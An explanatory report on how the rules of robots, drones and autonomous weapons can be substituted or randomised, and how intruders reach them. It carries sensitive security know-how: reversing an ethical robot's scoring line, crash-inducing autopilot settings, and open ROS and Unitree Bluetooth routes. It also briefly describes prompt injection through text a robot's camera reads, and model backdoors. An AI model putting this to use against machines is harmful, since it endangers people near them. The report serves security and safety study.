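# Tampering with the Rules of Robots and Autonomous Weapons

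## How an autonomous machine gets its rules and applies them

An autonomous machine chooses its own actions to reach a goal set by a person. A delivery robot picks its own path through a hospital, and some weapons can choose when to fire. Both use rules to make these choices. A rule here is any instruction, stored in the machine or produced while it runs, that determines which actions are preferred, permitted or forbidden. Examples include a speed limit, a no-go area on a map, and a number that gives an injury to a person more weight than a late parcel.

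Engineers, lawyers and commanders settle most of an autonomous machine's rules before it meets the situations they apply to. The machine stores these rules as files, database entries or the parameters of a trained model. This lets its owner change the rules without rebuilding the machine, but it also lets anyone else who can rewrite them make a working machine act against its owner without touching the motors or cameras. Such tampering takes two forms. In rule substitution, the intruder replaces the machine's rules with others that serve the intruder's purpose. In random rule injection, the intruder fills the rules with arbitrary values, so the machine behaves erratically and serves no chosen goal.

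### One decision, from sensor to motor

Nav2, an open-source navigation system for mobile robots, is a fair example of how a robot carries out a task such as bringing a parcel to a ward at the far end of a building. It runs on ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, which is software that carries messages between the parts of a robot.

The robot uses readings from scanners and cameras to fill in a cost map, a grid of its surroundings in which high values mark cells to avoid. A behaviour tree then determines what kind of step comes next. The tree is a branching plan of tasks (compute a path, follow it, back up if stuck), which Nav2 reads from a text file. The tree calls the planner, the component that proposes actions to reach a goal, to compute a path to the ward. The planner searches the open floor on some robots and keeps to a route graph, a stored network of lanes, on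 others. As the robot moves, the low-level controller repeatedly converts the path into speed and steering commands, which the motors execute.

No-go areas are a clearer example of rules than the tree and the route graph. In Nav2's tutorial *Navigating with Keepout Zones*, the rule is a picture. An engineer paints the forbidden areas onto an image of the floor plan, and a small settings file defines which shades mean "blocked" and which mean "free". The software turns each pixel into a number from 0 to 100. The robot never enters a cell with the value 100. It may cross cells with values from 1 to 99, but the higher the value, the sooner the planner tries to get it out. The planner and controller use separate cost maps, and the picture normally has to be included in both. If only the planner's map includes it, the robot plans around the zone, but nothing stops it if it strays over the edge.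 If only the controller's map includes it, the robot stays out, but its planned path may still run through the zone.

A machine can have a rule checker between its controller and motors that compares a proposed action with the rules and allows or blocks it. ROS's *nav2 collision monitor* is a simple example. It runs below the rest of Nav2 as an independent safety component and uses data from laser scanners, 3D point clouds, or infrared and sonar sensors. If something triggers one of its zones, the monitor slows or stops the robot; otherwise it passes the controller's command through. Because the monitor is independent, a corrupted path alone will not drive the robot into a wall. But with these sensors it detects only obstacles, so if someone had wiped the no-go map, it would let the robot enter an empty forbidden corridor.

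Some newer designs include a rule generator, a component that produces rules while the machine runs or during its preparation. Ordinary navigation of this kind doesn't need one. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) presents RoboGuard, in which a language model turns general safety rules into constraints for the robot's present surroundings. For the delivery robot, a standing policy such as "keep emergency exits clear" might become "never stop at door 4". RoboGuard uses linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time. In this notation, the door rule is □¬stop_at_door_4, where □ means "always" and ¬ means "not". Software can convert such a formula into a finite-state machine that accepts action sequences that obey it and rejects all others.

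*ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues, 2019) points out that the limits on a robot's joints are usually stored in an ordinary file that describes the robot's body. Few people would look for rules there. An attacker who got into the file system and removed those limits could destroy the machine.

### Written by hand, learned from data, generated on the spot

The origin of a rule matters to an intruder, and also to whoever has to notice the intrusion afterwards.

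Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, study a robot whose rules people wrote by hand. It heads for a target and avoids a hole in the ground, while a second robot, standing in for a human, wanders towards the hole. Before each move, the first robot simulates its available actions and scores the outcome for each party, for example 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. It should normally never bump into a human, but it may do so to prevent a fall, because a fall has a worse score than a collision. The physical robots scored outcomes using a weighted sum of distances and dangers instead. The robot succeeded every time when one human was in danger. When two were in danger, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

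Dennis and colleagues then rewrote this logic so that a program could verify it. Their version needs a severity score f for each outcome and a list that ranks whose safety comes first. For the first party on the list, the software keeps only the actions with the smallest sum of f over that party's outcomes. It then filters the remaining actions in the same way for the next party. The robot's whole ethics therefore fits in a short table and a short list, which are easy to read and edit. Nallur (2020) writes in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* that a small change in a related robot's code, even a typing error, could completely reverse its priorities. Experimenters have made such a change on purpose.

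A machine can learn its rules from examples. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes GenEth, a program that extracts a principle from the judgements of professional ethicists. GenEth scores two possible actions on features such as privacy and patient safety, takes the difference on each feature, and divides the space of possible differences into regions, each with a preferred action. The boundaries between regions are inequalities, so a person can read the principle. A vision-language-action model, by contrast, is a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written task directly into robot movements. Whatever it has learned about caution is spread across its numerical weights, so a person cannot read it as a list of rules. An inspector can establish that the weights differ from an earlier copy, but it is much harder to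 establish whether the earlier copy was sound.

That difficulty is roughly why Arkin, Wagner and Duncan kept neural-network-style learning out of the ethical components of the weapon design in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009). They allowed explicit constraints to change between missions, provided the operator saw an explanation of each change, but ruled out any learned change during a mission.

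Rules that a language model generates during operation are the shortest-lived. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model breaks a request such as "clean the kitchen" into steps, a translation module turns the steps into program calls or motor commands, and a feedback loop returns the observed result to the model for the next round. The appeal of this design is that the model can take context into account. The command "move forward" is harmless in open space but catastrophic near a cliff, and nobody can list every such situation in advance.

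The drawback is that the rule in force a moment ago may not be stored anywhere on disk. Only the material it came from persists: the model's weights, the safety policy, and the system prompt, which is the standing text that a language model receives before any conversation. An intruder who corrupts the model that writes constraints can influence every constraint it writes afterwards. Tampering is also hard to detect. Huang and colleagues cite research in which two wordings of the same harmless command led a robot to behave differently, so odd behaviour alone is weak evidence of tampering.

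### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known rule checker is the "ethical governor", a military robotics prototype that Ronald Arkin's laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology published in 2009. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out, and blocks lethal actions that break its encoded constraints. Dennis and Fisher report that it is generally credited as the first implementation of explicit ethical reasoning in a machine.

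The governor first converts sensor data and mission information into logical statements, such as "the system has identified the target" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". It then retrieves every active constraint from long-term and short-term memory. Long-term memory holds prohibitions from the laws of war, which rarely change. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission, including obligations, which name the targets the machine must engage. The governor tests the prohibitions first, and a single violation blocks the shot. If the attack violates none, at least one obligation must require it, because Arkin and colleagues hold that permission alone does not justify lethal force. After the attack passes both tests, the governor searches for a combination of weapon and release position that keeps collateral damage acceptable, given the target's military importance.

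In one simulated test, which re-enacted an event the Associated Press reported in 2006, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery inside an area where it had authority to fire. The prohibition on attacking cultural property applied, so the governor suppressed the attack.

Given the order of these tests, an intruder who deleted every constraint would stop the weapon from firing altogether, because no obligation would remain to justify a shot. Replacing the constraints with random values would have less predictable effects. It might disable the weapon or switch off a prohibition, since each constraint has a field that marks it as active or inactive, and the governor ignores the inactive ones. To make the machine attack people of their choosing, the intruder would have to choose replacements that affect both the prohibitions and the obligations.

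There is also a door that leaves the constraints alone. Arkin and colleagues let the operator reverse the governor's verdict, by the formula

final permission to fire = governor's permission XOR operator's override

where XOR ("exclusive or") is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. An override therefore flips whatever the governor decided. Flipping "fire" to "do not fire" takes one operator, immediately. The opposite flip should require coded authorisation from two separate people, and the designers add that it might be wise to leave that option out entirely. All of this remained a proof of concept in simulation, with constraints that its designers did not intend for a real battlefield.

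### Changed rules and deceived sensors

The governor's decision also depends on the statements it receives. Its designers assumed that targets can be identified accurately despite the confusion of war, and Dennis and Fisher note that the designers' test scenarios supplied the right information from the start. If the perception software labels a hospital as an ammunition depot, even a governor that has perfect rules and applies them correctly will treat the hospital as a depot.

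Sensor deception, in which an attacker feeds a machine false information, is a different attack from rule tampering. False GPS signals can make a delivery robot mistake its location and apply its no-go zones in the wrong places. An altered road sign can give a car the wrong speed limit even if the car's speed rule is sound. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who edits caution signs out of a robot's camera images so that the robot enters a hazardous area. Moulard and colleagues imagine a robot that follows a person and drives faster the further away the person seems. A malicious tracking component reports a false distance, and the robot suddenly accelerates. In all these cases, comparing the stored rules with an approved copy would find nothing wrong.

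Language models blur the line between deceiving a robot's sensors and tampering with its rules. A conventional robot that photographs a poster in a corridor records only an image, but a robot with a language model may read the words and treat them as an order. In an attack called prompt injection, someone places instructions in material that a language model reads so that it treats them as orders. The words enter through the camera, as in sensor deception, and the system prompt on disk stays the same, but the rule that governs the robot's next action has changed. Huang and colleagues classify attacks by target, so they count prompt injection as an attack on the reasoning layer, separate from attacks on low-level perception. That seems the more useful choice here, but it leaves a hard case. If a rule generator writes constraints to suit the scene, a false picture of the scene can produce a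 wrong constraint even when the policy and the model are both intact.

### People who supervise and people who attack

The harm a changed rule can do depends partly on whether a person can intervene between the machine's decision and its action. With a human in the loop, a person approves each critical action. With a human on the loop, a person watches the machine and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, no person can intervene in time. This last category includes a weapon with an attentive operator if the weapon acts faster than the operator can react.

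Arkin and colleagues describe a similar scale in different terms. A robot that serves as an extension of a soldier stays under direct human authority, especially for lethal force. Under "command by negation", a human monitors the machine and can override it. An autonomous robot needs no human authorisation beyond the assignment of its mission. The two scales match only loosely, because this autonomous robot may still have an operator with an emergency stop.

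Delivery robots often have less supervision. Nav2 suggests that a robot could message an operator after a total failure, such as by email or text. A robot that runs smoothly on substituted rules has not failed in that sense, so it sends no message. Random values are more likely to trigger an alert because they tend to cause failures.

An outside attacker starts with the exposed parts of the machine: its sensors, its wireless links, its remote-control application and, on a robot with a language model, its microphone. Huang and colleagues call an attacker "black-box" if they know nothing of the system's internals and can only communicate with it. They consider such attacks the most common and often less powerful. An insider, such as an operator, developer or maintenance technician, may have legitimate access to the files that hold the rules. Participants in the *Robot Security Study* by agROBOfood,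 a European network for robots in farming and food, also listed the "evil consultant", USB devices plugged directly into robots, and insecure networks supplied by third parties.

Suppliers have access to the rules before the owner first switches the machine on. Moulard and colleagues warn that a third-party component may be malicious from the start or be compromised during distribution. Sinha and colleagues explain that robot builders also often adopt large models whose training data they cannot fully see, and may inherit a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A hostile state can recruit an insider or pressure a supplier. In war, it can also falsify navigation signals over a wide area, or capture a machine and study its stored rules.

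Moulard and colleagues rate such threats on five criteria, each worth up to three points. Unauthorised changes to configuration values score the full 15, as do changes to the file system by someone with physical access. Unauthenticated access to the robot's remote application interface scores 11, and taking over its long-range communications scores 10. These scores are judgements from a draft document about robots in general, not measured frequencies, but they suggest that people with direct access to the stored rules deserve at least as much attention as strangers on the network. An accidental misconfiguration by an honest user also scores 15, which fits the idea behind random rule injection that a wrong value can do damage whether or not anyone planned its effect.

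## Altering the rule that ranks a robot's actions

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) turned a helpful robot into a harmful one by changing a single line of its code. The change altered only the rule that ranked the robot's possible actions. Its motors, its information about the world and its ability to predict what a person would do next stayed the same. This is about the simplest form of rule substitution, and the rule is short enough to work through by hand.

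### A shell game with two robots

In a shell game, a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups and a player bets on which cup it is. Vanderelst and Winfield imagine a player whose robot assistant has X-ray vision and can point out the correct cup. Their laboratory version used two Nao robots, humanoids about 60 cm tall, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. One robot played the human and the other the assistant. Two marked spots on the floor served as buttons in place of the cups, and a robot pressed a button by walking onto it. The correct button brought a reward and the wrong one a penalty. Only the assistant received the answer at the start of each trial, so the human had to guess.

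The assistant had an "ethical layer", software on top of its ordinary controller that could block an action or force one. About once a second, the layer's generation module listed five possible actions: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button. A prediction module then calculated where both players would end up after each action. It assumed that the human was heading for the button closest to her direction of travel, and it extended both players' paths at their estimated speeds. If the paths came within half a metre, the module predicted that both players would stop there, because both robots had obstacle avoidance. It also assumed that the human would obey any pointing gesture. An evaluation module scored the predicted outcomes and enforced the action with the highest score if the highest and lowest scores differed by more than 0.2.

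With its original rule, the assistant stood still when the human walked towards the correct button. When she walked towards the wrong one, it waved its arms to point out the other, and she changed course.

Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the line and ran the trials again. A competitive version of the robot went for the correct button itself, whatever the human did. In a blog post about the experiment, *The Dark side of Ethical Robots*, Winfield (2016) adds that it blocked the human's path when she had chosen correctly. An aggressive version did not try to win. It pointed the human to the wrong button if she was heading for the correct one, and did nothing if she was already heading for the wrong one.

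### How one line reverses the choice

For each player, the evaluation module computes

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is that player's predicted final distance, in metres, from the wrong button. The score climbs from near 0 to near 1 as d grows, and it passes 0.5 at 25 centimetres. It therefore measures how well a player has avoided the wrong button, which in this game is nearly the same as winning. The line that Vanderelst and Winfield edited turns the two players' scores into one score for the action:

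- helpful robot: q = q of the human
- competitive robot: q = q of the robot
- aggressive robot: q = −(q of the human)

This example assumes the buttons are 2 metres apart, though any distance much over half a metre gives a similar result. A human who ends up on the wrong button has d = 0, so q = 1/(1 + e^2.5), or about 0.08. On the correct button, d = 2 and q is 1 to seven decimal places. If the players' paths meet only when both head for the same button, the human's score for each of the robot's actions is as follows.

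| Robot's action | Human was heading for the wrong button | Human was heading for the correct button |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Walk to the correct button | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Walk to the wrong button | 0.08 to almost 1, depending on where the two meet | 1.00 |
| Point to the correct button | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Point to the wrong button | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The helpful robot chooses the action with the highest score in the column. If the human is heading for the wrong button, the robot points to the correct one. If she is heading for the correct button, four actions tie for the highest score, and in the trials the robot stayed where it was. The aggressive robot reverses the sign of every score, so the lowest becomes the highest. If the human is heading for the correct button, its best action is to point to the wrong one. If she is heading for the wrong button, no action scores higher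 than standing still. The gap between the best and worst scores is about 0.92 under either rule, so the 0.2 threshold does not restrain the reversed rule.

The competitive robot scores actions by its own distance from the wrong button. If it starts midway between the two buttons, standing still scores 0.9994 and walking to the correct button scores very slightly higher. This small difference determines which action is chosen, because the layer uses the threshold only to compare the highest score with the lowest.

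All three robots depend on the same module to predict a person's goal and her response to a gesture. The designers wrote it to help her, but an intruder could also use it instead of writing such software from scratch.

The demonstration was small and staged, though. Vanderelst and Winfield had full access to the code and made the change themselves, so the result shows how large an edit is needed but not how an outsider would make it. An overhead camera system tracked the robots, and a desktop computer controlled them. The plots show three repetitions of each condition, which is enough to illustrate a behaviour but not to estimate a success rate. The "human" was a robot programmed to follow every gesture, whereas a real player would presumably stop trusting the assistant after a few losses.

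### Random scores in the same robot

Suppose the intruder replaces the five scores in every cycle with new random numbers, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Vanderelst and Winfield did not test this, so what follows is a calculation from their settings.

The layer acts only if the highest and lowest scores differ by more than 0.2. For five such numbers, the probability that all of them fall within a span r is 5r⁴ − 4r⁵, or 0.0067 for r = 0.2. The layer therefore acts in about 99% of cycles. No action has an advantage, so each wins about one cycle in five. The robot has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.801⁵) of pointing to the wrong button at least once in five cycles, or roughly five seconds.

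Random tampering does less harm than the reversed rule, under which the human loses every game. The random scores have no connection with the right answer, so a robot that points to the wrong button is just as likely to point to the correct one a second later. The human follows the latest gesture, so she is as likely to finish on one button as on the other. Leaving aside games in which the robots block each other, she loses half the time, as she would with no assistant.

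The random robot is also much easier to catch. It switches to a different action in about four cycles out of five, and has about a 1 in 625 chance of keeping to one action for five cycles in a row. Anyone watching would notice within seconds. The aggressive robot looks exactly like the helpful one to an onlooker who doesn't know the answer. In about half the games it stands still, and in the other half it points to the button that the human was not heading for. Only the results reveal the tampering. A player who guesses blindly loses five games in a row about 3% of the time, so if results were recorded, a short run of losses would be good grounds for suspicion.

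The effect of random values depends on which part of the rule they replace. If the intruder draws the five scores once and freezes them, the robot repeats a single action indefinitely, with a one-in-five chance that the action is pointing to the wrong button. If the intruder instead replaces the 10 in the formula with an arbitrary number, almost any negative number reverses the ranking as thoroughly as a deliberate change of sign. A large number in place of the 0.25 pushes every score close to 0, so the scores never differ by 0.2 and the layer never intervenes. An intruder who picks values blindly can therefore, by luck, cause a steady fault that looks purposeful.

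Also, most of the arbitrary actions in the shell game do the human little harm. Many machines have far fewer harmless actions available at any moment.

### Arbitrary and chosen values on a real robot

In *Securing Autonomous Service Robots through Fuzzing, Detection, and Mitigation*, Wang, Tok and colleagues (2020) compared arbitrary values with chosen ones on a real robot. They falsified sensor readings without changing the rules, so this is strictly sensor deception, but the comparison is still useful here because they tested each method on the same robot, with the same goals and 30 attempts per goal.

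Wang and colleagues tested three ways of tampering with a programmable cleaning robot that used an ultrasonic sensor to avoid obstacles. The main goal was to make it hit one, and a sound within 5 cm of the obstacle counted as a crash. They first used a general-purpose tool that produced distances scattered across the sensor's range. It failed every time because the distance to a wall should shrink steadily as the robot approaches, and the control program discarded readings that jumped about. Next they supplied a plausible false reading at a random moment, which worked in 5 of 30 attempts. Their own tool, RoboFuzz, tracked the robot's state until it was close to an obstacle, then fed it distances that rose smoothly, as if the obstacle were moving away. That worked in all 30. For a second goal, keeping the robot out of the next room, the three methods succeeded 0, 3 and 28 times.

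As in the shell-game calculation, knowledge of the machine helped far more than access to its inputs alone. But arbitrary values failed so completely because this control program filtered out implausible distances. The ethical layer has no such filter for its scores and would act on nonsense in 99 cycles out of 100, so arbitrary rules may work better than arbitrary readings did.

### Bad settings in drone autopilots

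The largest body of evidence on wrong values inside control software comes from drones. An autopilot is the program that keeps a drone stable and flies it along its route. The open-source autopilots ArduPilot and PX4 are widely used commercially. They let operators adjust hundreds of numerical settings, many of which can be changed by radio during a flight. Some are plainly rules, such as the steepest angle at which the drone may lean or the lowest height at which it may release a parachute. Others are tuning values that determine how hard the drone corrects an error.

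Researchers look for dangerous settings by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of random or semi-random inputs to find those that make it fail. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *RVFuzzer*, did this with autopilots connected to flight simulators. A drone can go badly wrong while its software runs without an error message, so they needed a physical test of failure. Their detector takes the gap between the state the controller is aiming for, r, and the state the sensors report, x, and averages it over a time window w:

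deviation = (1/w) ∫ |r(s) − x(s)| ds

If the average exceeds a threshold, the new setting has destabilised the drone. Once a value is high enough to cause instability, raising it further normally maintains or worsens the effect, so the tool can narrow its search to the value at which instability begins.

Kim and colleagues found 89 faults in the way ArduPilot and PX4 check their settings, 87 of them previously unknown. In some cases the software failed to enforce the permitted range, and in others it enforced a range that included values that could crash the vehicle. An attacker who knows such a value needs only one ordinary-looking command from the ground station, with no malicious code or false GPS signal. A dishonest operator could claim afterwards to have followed the specification. Kim and colleagues explain that an attacker without this knowledge would find it hard to bring a drone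 down discreetly, because autopilots reject many bad values and their control loops absorb the effects of others.

Checking each setting separately is not enough either, because values that are each within their permitted range can be harmful in combination. Han, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Control Parameters Considered Harmful*, searched for such combinations among 20 ArduPilot settings. They trained a neural network on flight logs to predict the drone's next state, then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines the most promising candidates, to find combinations that would disrupt the drone's flight. Simulated flights confirmed that 2,036 of the 2,319 combinations it found were harmful. In 968 cases the motors risked running out of thrust, and in 500 the drone strayed from its path.

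In another 564 of the confirmed cases, the autopilot's own rule checker recognised the combination as faulty and blocked take-off, but accepted the same combination once the drone was in the air. Han and colleagues also tested 106 harmful combinations on real drones. In one of those flights, the drone veered off its route. The pilot switched it to landing mode by remote control, but it still could not stabilise and kept drifting.

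The obvious remedy is to narrow the permitted ranges, but that reduces flexibility. A strict set of ranges that Han and colleagues worked out allowed 28 of the combinations they had tested, one of which was harmful. A looser set allowed 236, of which 133 were harmful.

A drone can also break a safety rule while flying perfectly steadily. Kim, Ozmen and colleagues (2021), in *PGFUZZ*, wrote 56 such rules in a temporal logic with time limits and searched three autopilots for ways to violate them. ArduPilot's documentation, for example, allows a parachute release only under four conditions, which in simplified form give

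□(parachute released → motors armed ∧ no aerobatic mode ∧ not climbing ∧ above minimum height)

where □ again means "always" and ∧ means "and". Their tool computes how far the drone is from breaking the rule and prefers inputs that shrink the distance. It turned out that ArduPilot did not properly check the first three conditions, so a drone could release its parachute while climbing, and crash. In 48 hours the tool found 156 unknown faults, of which developers confirmed 106. An attacker could trigger 77% of the violations by changing settings alone. Kim, Ozmen and colleagues deliberately left out crude sabotage such as a command to stop the motors in flight, on the grounds that monitoring software can easily recognise it.

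These totals come from tools built to find failures, so they don't measure how likely a randomly chosen setting is to bring down a drone. Most of the failures also occurred in simulators, and when Kim and colleagues published, developers had confirmed only eight of their 87 new faults. *ConTest*, a later tool for the same two autopilots, found 253 faults, of which 58 were new. *RisConFix* (2025) proposes using a language model to repair risky drone configurations, and *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) aims to find logic flaws in open-source autopilots automatically.

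Fuzzing is less informative about detecting attacks during a flight. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) argues that existing detectors respond only to a distinct anomaly or a visible loss of performance, and miss the gradual loss of stability that comes first. If that is right, an attacker who degrades a drone gradually has more time before detection than one who makes it tumble.

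### Do explicit ethical rules make a robot more dangerous?

Winfield drew opposite conclusions from the same experiment. In his 2016 post he wrote that engineers should build ethical robots because the benefits far outweighed the risks, and that for driverless cars there might be no choice. His solution was to make the robot's ethics impossible to hack. The conference version of the paper, *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018), ends with serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all, and gives driverless cars as an example.

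In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield explained the change. A dishonest manufacturer might build in behaviour that exploits its customers. If the robot's ethics were adjustable, a user or technician might choose bad settings, by accident or on purpose. Worst of all, hackers might alter the ethics of a whole fleet of cars and turn them into weapons. Winfield accepted that cars without explicit ethics can be hacked too, but he thought them much harder to weaponise. A small number of rules determine how an explicitly ethical robot behaves, so an attacker who gains access to those rules controls all the behaviour that depends on them.

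A year later, in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), he called those few lines "a single point of vulnerability". He conceded that hackers can attack any robot, but argued that the consequences are unusually dangerous when they compromise a set of ethical rules.

Two of his co-authors in that paper give less weight to arguments from misuse, although neither was answering him directly. Adam Poulsen holds that possible misuse is not a good reason to stop research on moral machines, since people raise the same worry about every new technology. Erica Neely points out that although someone can drop a heavy object from a window onto a passer-by, nobody concludes that all objects should be light.

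The drone studies give the concession more weight than Winfield did. ArduPilot has no ethical layer, yet one bad setting can crash the vehicle it flies. Single points of vulnerability are common in machines without explicit ethics. An ethical layer also lets tampering target a person. A corrupted gain makes a drone fall wherever it is, while the reversed score made the assistant work inconspicuously against one particular person.

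But the aim came from the prediction module, which a machine can have without any ethics. A driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will walk just to avoid them. If it also ranks its options with a short formula, reversing that formula would be just as dangerous whether or not anyone called it ethical. Winfield's argument then applies to a much wider class of machines than he intended, and leaving out the ethical rules would not make them much safer. His argument is strongest for a robot that models people only to treat them well, like the shell-game assistant.

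Readers of Winfield's 2016 post thought that ethical rules don't have to sit in one place. One suggested a separate processor, wired directly into the motor controls, that would shut them down whenever a predicted outcome would harm a person. Reversing the main ranking would then leave the second check intact. Another proposed using one evaluation both to choose a goal and to choose an effective way of reaching it, so that a reversed sign would produce a malicious goal and an ineffective method. That might defeat a careless intruder, but one who understood the design would reverse the sign only for the choice of goal. Rules kept in one place, as in the robot that Dennis and colleagues studied, are easier to verify.

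According to Winfield, the only explicitly ethical robots in 2019 were a handful of laboratory prototypes. There was no record of the accidents such rules prevent or the attacks they invite, so nobody can yet compare the two by counting cases.

### A server that vouches for the rules

Vanderelst and Winfield suggested a technical defence but did not build it. The robot would connect to a secure server to have its ethical rules authenticated. In Winfield's 2016 post, the server issues a cryptographic "ethics ticket", and the robot cannot switch on its ethical functions without one.

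Their accounts differ on what should happen when the check fails. In the 2016 paper, failure disables the robot, while in the Robohub article it disables only the ethics and the robot keeps running. The second option would do little harm with the shell-game assistant, which would presumably just stand there and leave the human to guess. It would be a poor choice for a machine whose rules restrain it, such as a weapon with an ethical governor, because an intruder who could not alter the rules might remove them by cutting the network connection. Disabling the whole machine prevents this, but it lets the same intruder halt an entire fleet, and a drone in the air or a car on a motorway may still be dangerous after its software stops.

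The server would also need to check the code that evaluates outcomes, since that code contained the altered line in the experiment. A server that inspected only a separate file of ethical rules would have issued a ticket to the aggressive robot. One of Winfield's readers similarly argued that authentication should cover the integrity of the system rather than its ethics in particular.

Vanderelst and Winfield called the scheme feasible but thought it unlikely to stop determined hackers or unethical designers. Winfield added in 2018 that attackers might steal the authentication keys. Digital signatures on the rules would face the same problem. A dishonest manufacturer would not need to steal keys, because it could submit harmful rules for approval as its own. Winfield saw no technical remedy for that case, only the deterrent of damage to the company's reputation if someone found out, and some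 help from ethical standards for robot design.

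## How intruders reach the control software of robots and industrial machines

Vanderelst and Winfield could change their robot's ranking rule because they had full access to its code. An outsider must first gain write access to the machine, usually through an ordinary lapse in computer security such as a missing password. An intruder with full control of a robot's computer can change any rule stored there and the software that enforces it. Security researchers normally stop once they have that control, so they show that someone could have rewritten a particular robot's rules, but seldom that anyone did.

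### Open network services

*Hacking Robots Before Skynet* (Cerrudo and Apa, 2017), a paper for the security firm IOActive, describes nearly 50 flaws in robot software from six companies. The products examined included the Nao, the model in the shell game. Most of the robots ran services that a computer or phone could reach over a network, and some of the important ones required no username or password. Most also failed to check whether a person installing an application or a system update had permission. Cerrudo and Apa warned that an attacker who got in this way could switch off a robot's collision avoidance.

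The researchers did not have all the physical robots, so they worked mostly on phone applications, firmware (the built-in software that runs a device) and other components, and described the work as less than a full audit. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) reports that the firm later broke into real industrial robot arms, and that in 2018 it infected Nao and Pepper robots with demonstration ransomware that also blocked a factory reset.

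The Robot Operating System (ROS) had a similar gap. *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (2018) reports that the system's designers deliberately left security out because they had no clear model of the threats and were not security experts. In the first version of ROS, a central program called the master keeps track of the robot's components and does not verify what connects to it. The master also holds the robot's parameters, which are stored settings such as a maximum speed. Any program that connects can overwrite them, so an intruder can change some of the robot's rules as well as send it commands.

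Researchers at Brown University scanned the public internet in 2017 and 2018 and found more than 100 computers running an exposed master. They reported that up to 19 of the systems were fully operational robots (Brown University, 2018). They also showed that they could watch through the cameras of such robots and make the robots move.

The exposure of robots' control software to the internet is much better documented than attacks on it. In *Understanding the Internet-Wide Vulnerability Landscape for ROS-based Robotic Vehicles*, Chen, Der and colleagues (2024) repeated an earlier internet scan for systems running the Robot Operating System (ROS). In autumn 2023 they found about 194 exposed systems per scan, up from about 123. Cleaning robots, which were absent from the earlier results, accounted for most of the increase, and the share of systems at research institutions fell from about 70%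 to 35%. An average scan also found ten autonomous vehicles and eight drones. They also set up decoy ROS systems to see who would contact them. Some visitors were looking specifically for ROS, but none of those seemed malicious.

ROS 2 can authenticate components and encrypt their messages, but only if someone turns these features on. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) explains that managing the necessary certificates is so burdensome that teams often go without security altogether. The same survey cites the robot security company Alias Robotics, which counted more than 643 publicly reachable services in 34 countries running DDS, the messaging layer under ROS 2. Other industries use DDS too, so some of these services may be unrelated to robots. With language models, open services can now also expose the system prompt, a new kind of rule. *Network-Exposed Configuration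 Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots* (2026) describes a social robot whose system prompt an intruder could replace over the network.

### Wireless pairing

Many commercial robots accept a Bluetooth connection during set-up so that the owner can send them Wi-Fi details. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in this step on robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that the robots encrypted the exchange with built-in keys that Makris had already published, so a stranger within Bluetooth range could pass as an authorised user. The robot would then execute text from the network settings as a command, with full privileges.

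NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a command injection flaw in two four-legged Unitree robots, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1. Because these models share firmware, an infected robot could look for other Unitree robots nearby and take them over without human help. The published demonstration only restarted the robot. Unitree announced on 29 September 2025 that it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them soon.

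Eleven months later, the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed another wireless route into the G1, which weighs about 40 kg. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the robot gave any nearby device an encrypted copy of its secret key. Unitree's cloud service would decrypt that copy for anyone with a free account, without checking whether they owned the robot. An intruder could then use a memory error in the robot's Bluetooth software to get in. According to Laflamme, the intruder could tamper with the robot's rules by disabling collision detection, altering the movement logic or replacing the AI models on board. He also got one robot to attack another, though he tested this with only two robots in the same room.

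Unitree repaired the cloud service by early August 2026, which closed the route to other people's robots. The flaws in the robot itself are harder to fix, because new firmware has to reach every machine. On 28 August, The Hacker News reported in *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) that it could not verify any firmware release that fixed them in the G1's educational version. Owners could also still recover the keys to their own robots, which leaves organisations that own them at risk from insiders.

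### Updates, maintenance and suppliers

A software update can overwrite the files that hold a robot's rules, so the robot needs to verify that the update came from its maker. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested a window-cleaning robot, the HOBOT S7 Pro, and found that it accepted new firmware data without a digital signature, a cryptographic mark that shows who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since. They sent only harmless test data. They also examined a powered exoskeleton, the Hypershell X, which protected its updates with a checksum, a number computed from the file to reveal accidental damage. A checksum does not prevent deliberate tampering, because anyone who alters the file can compute a new one.

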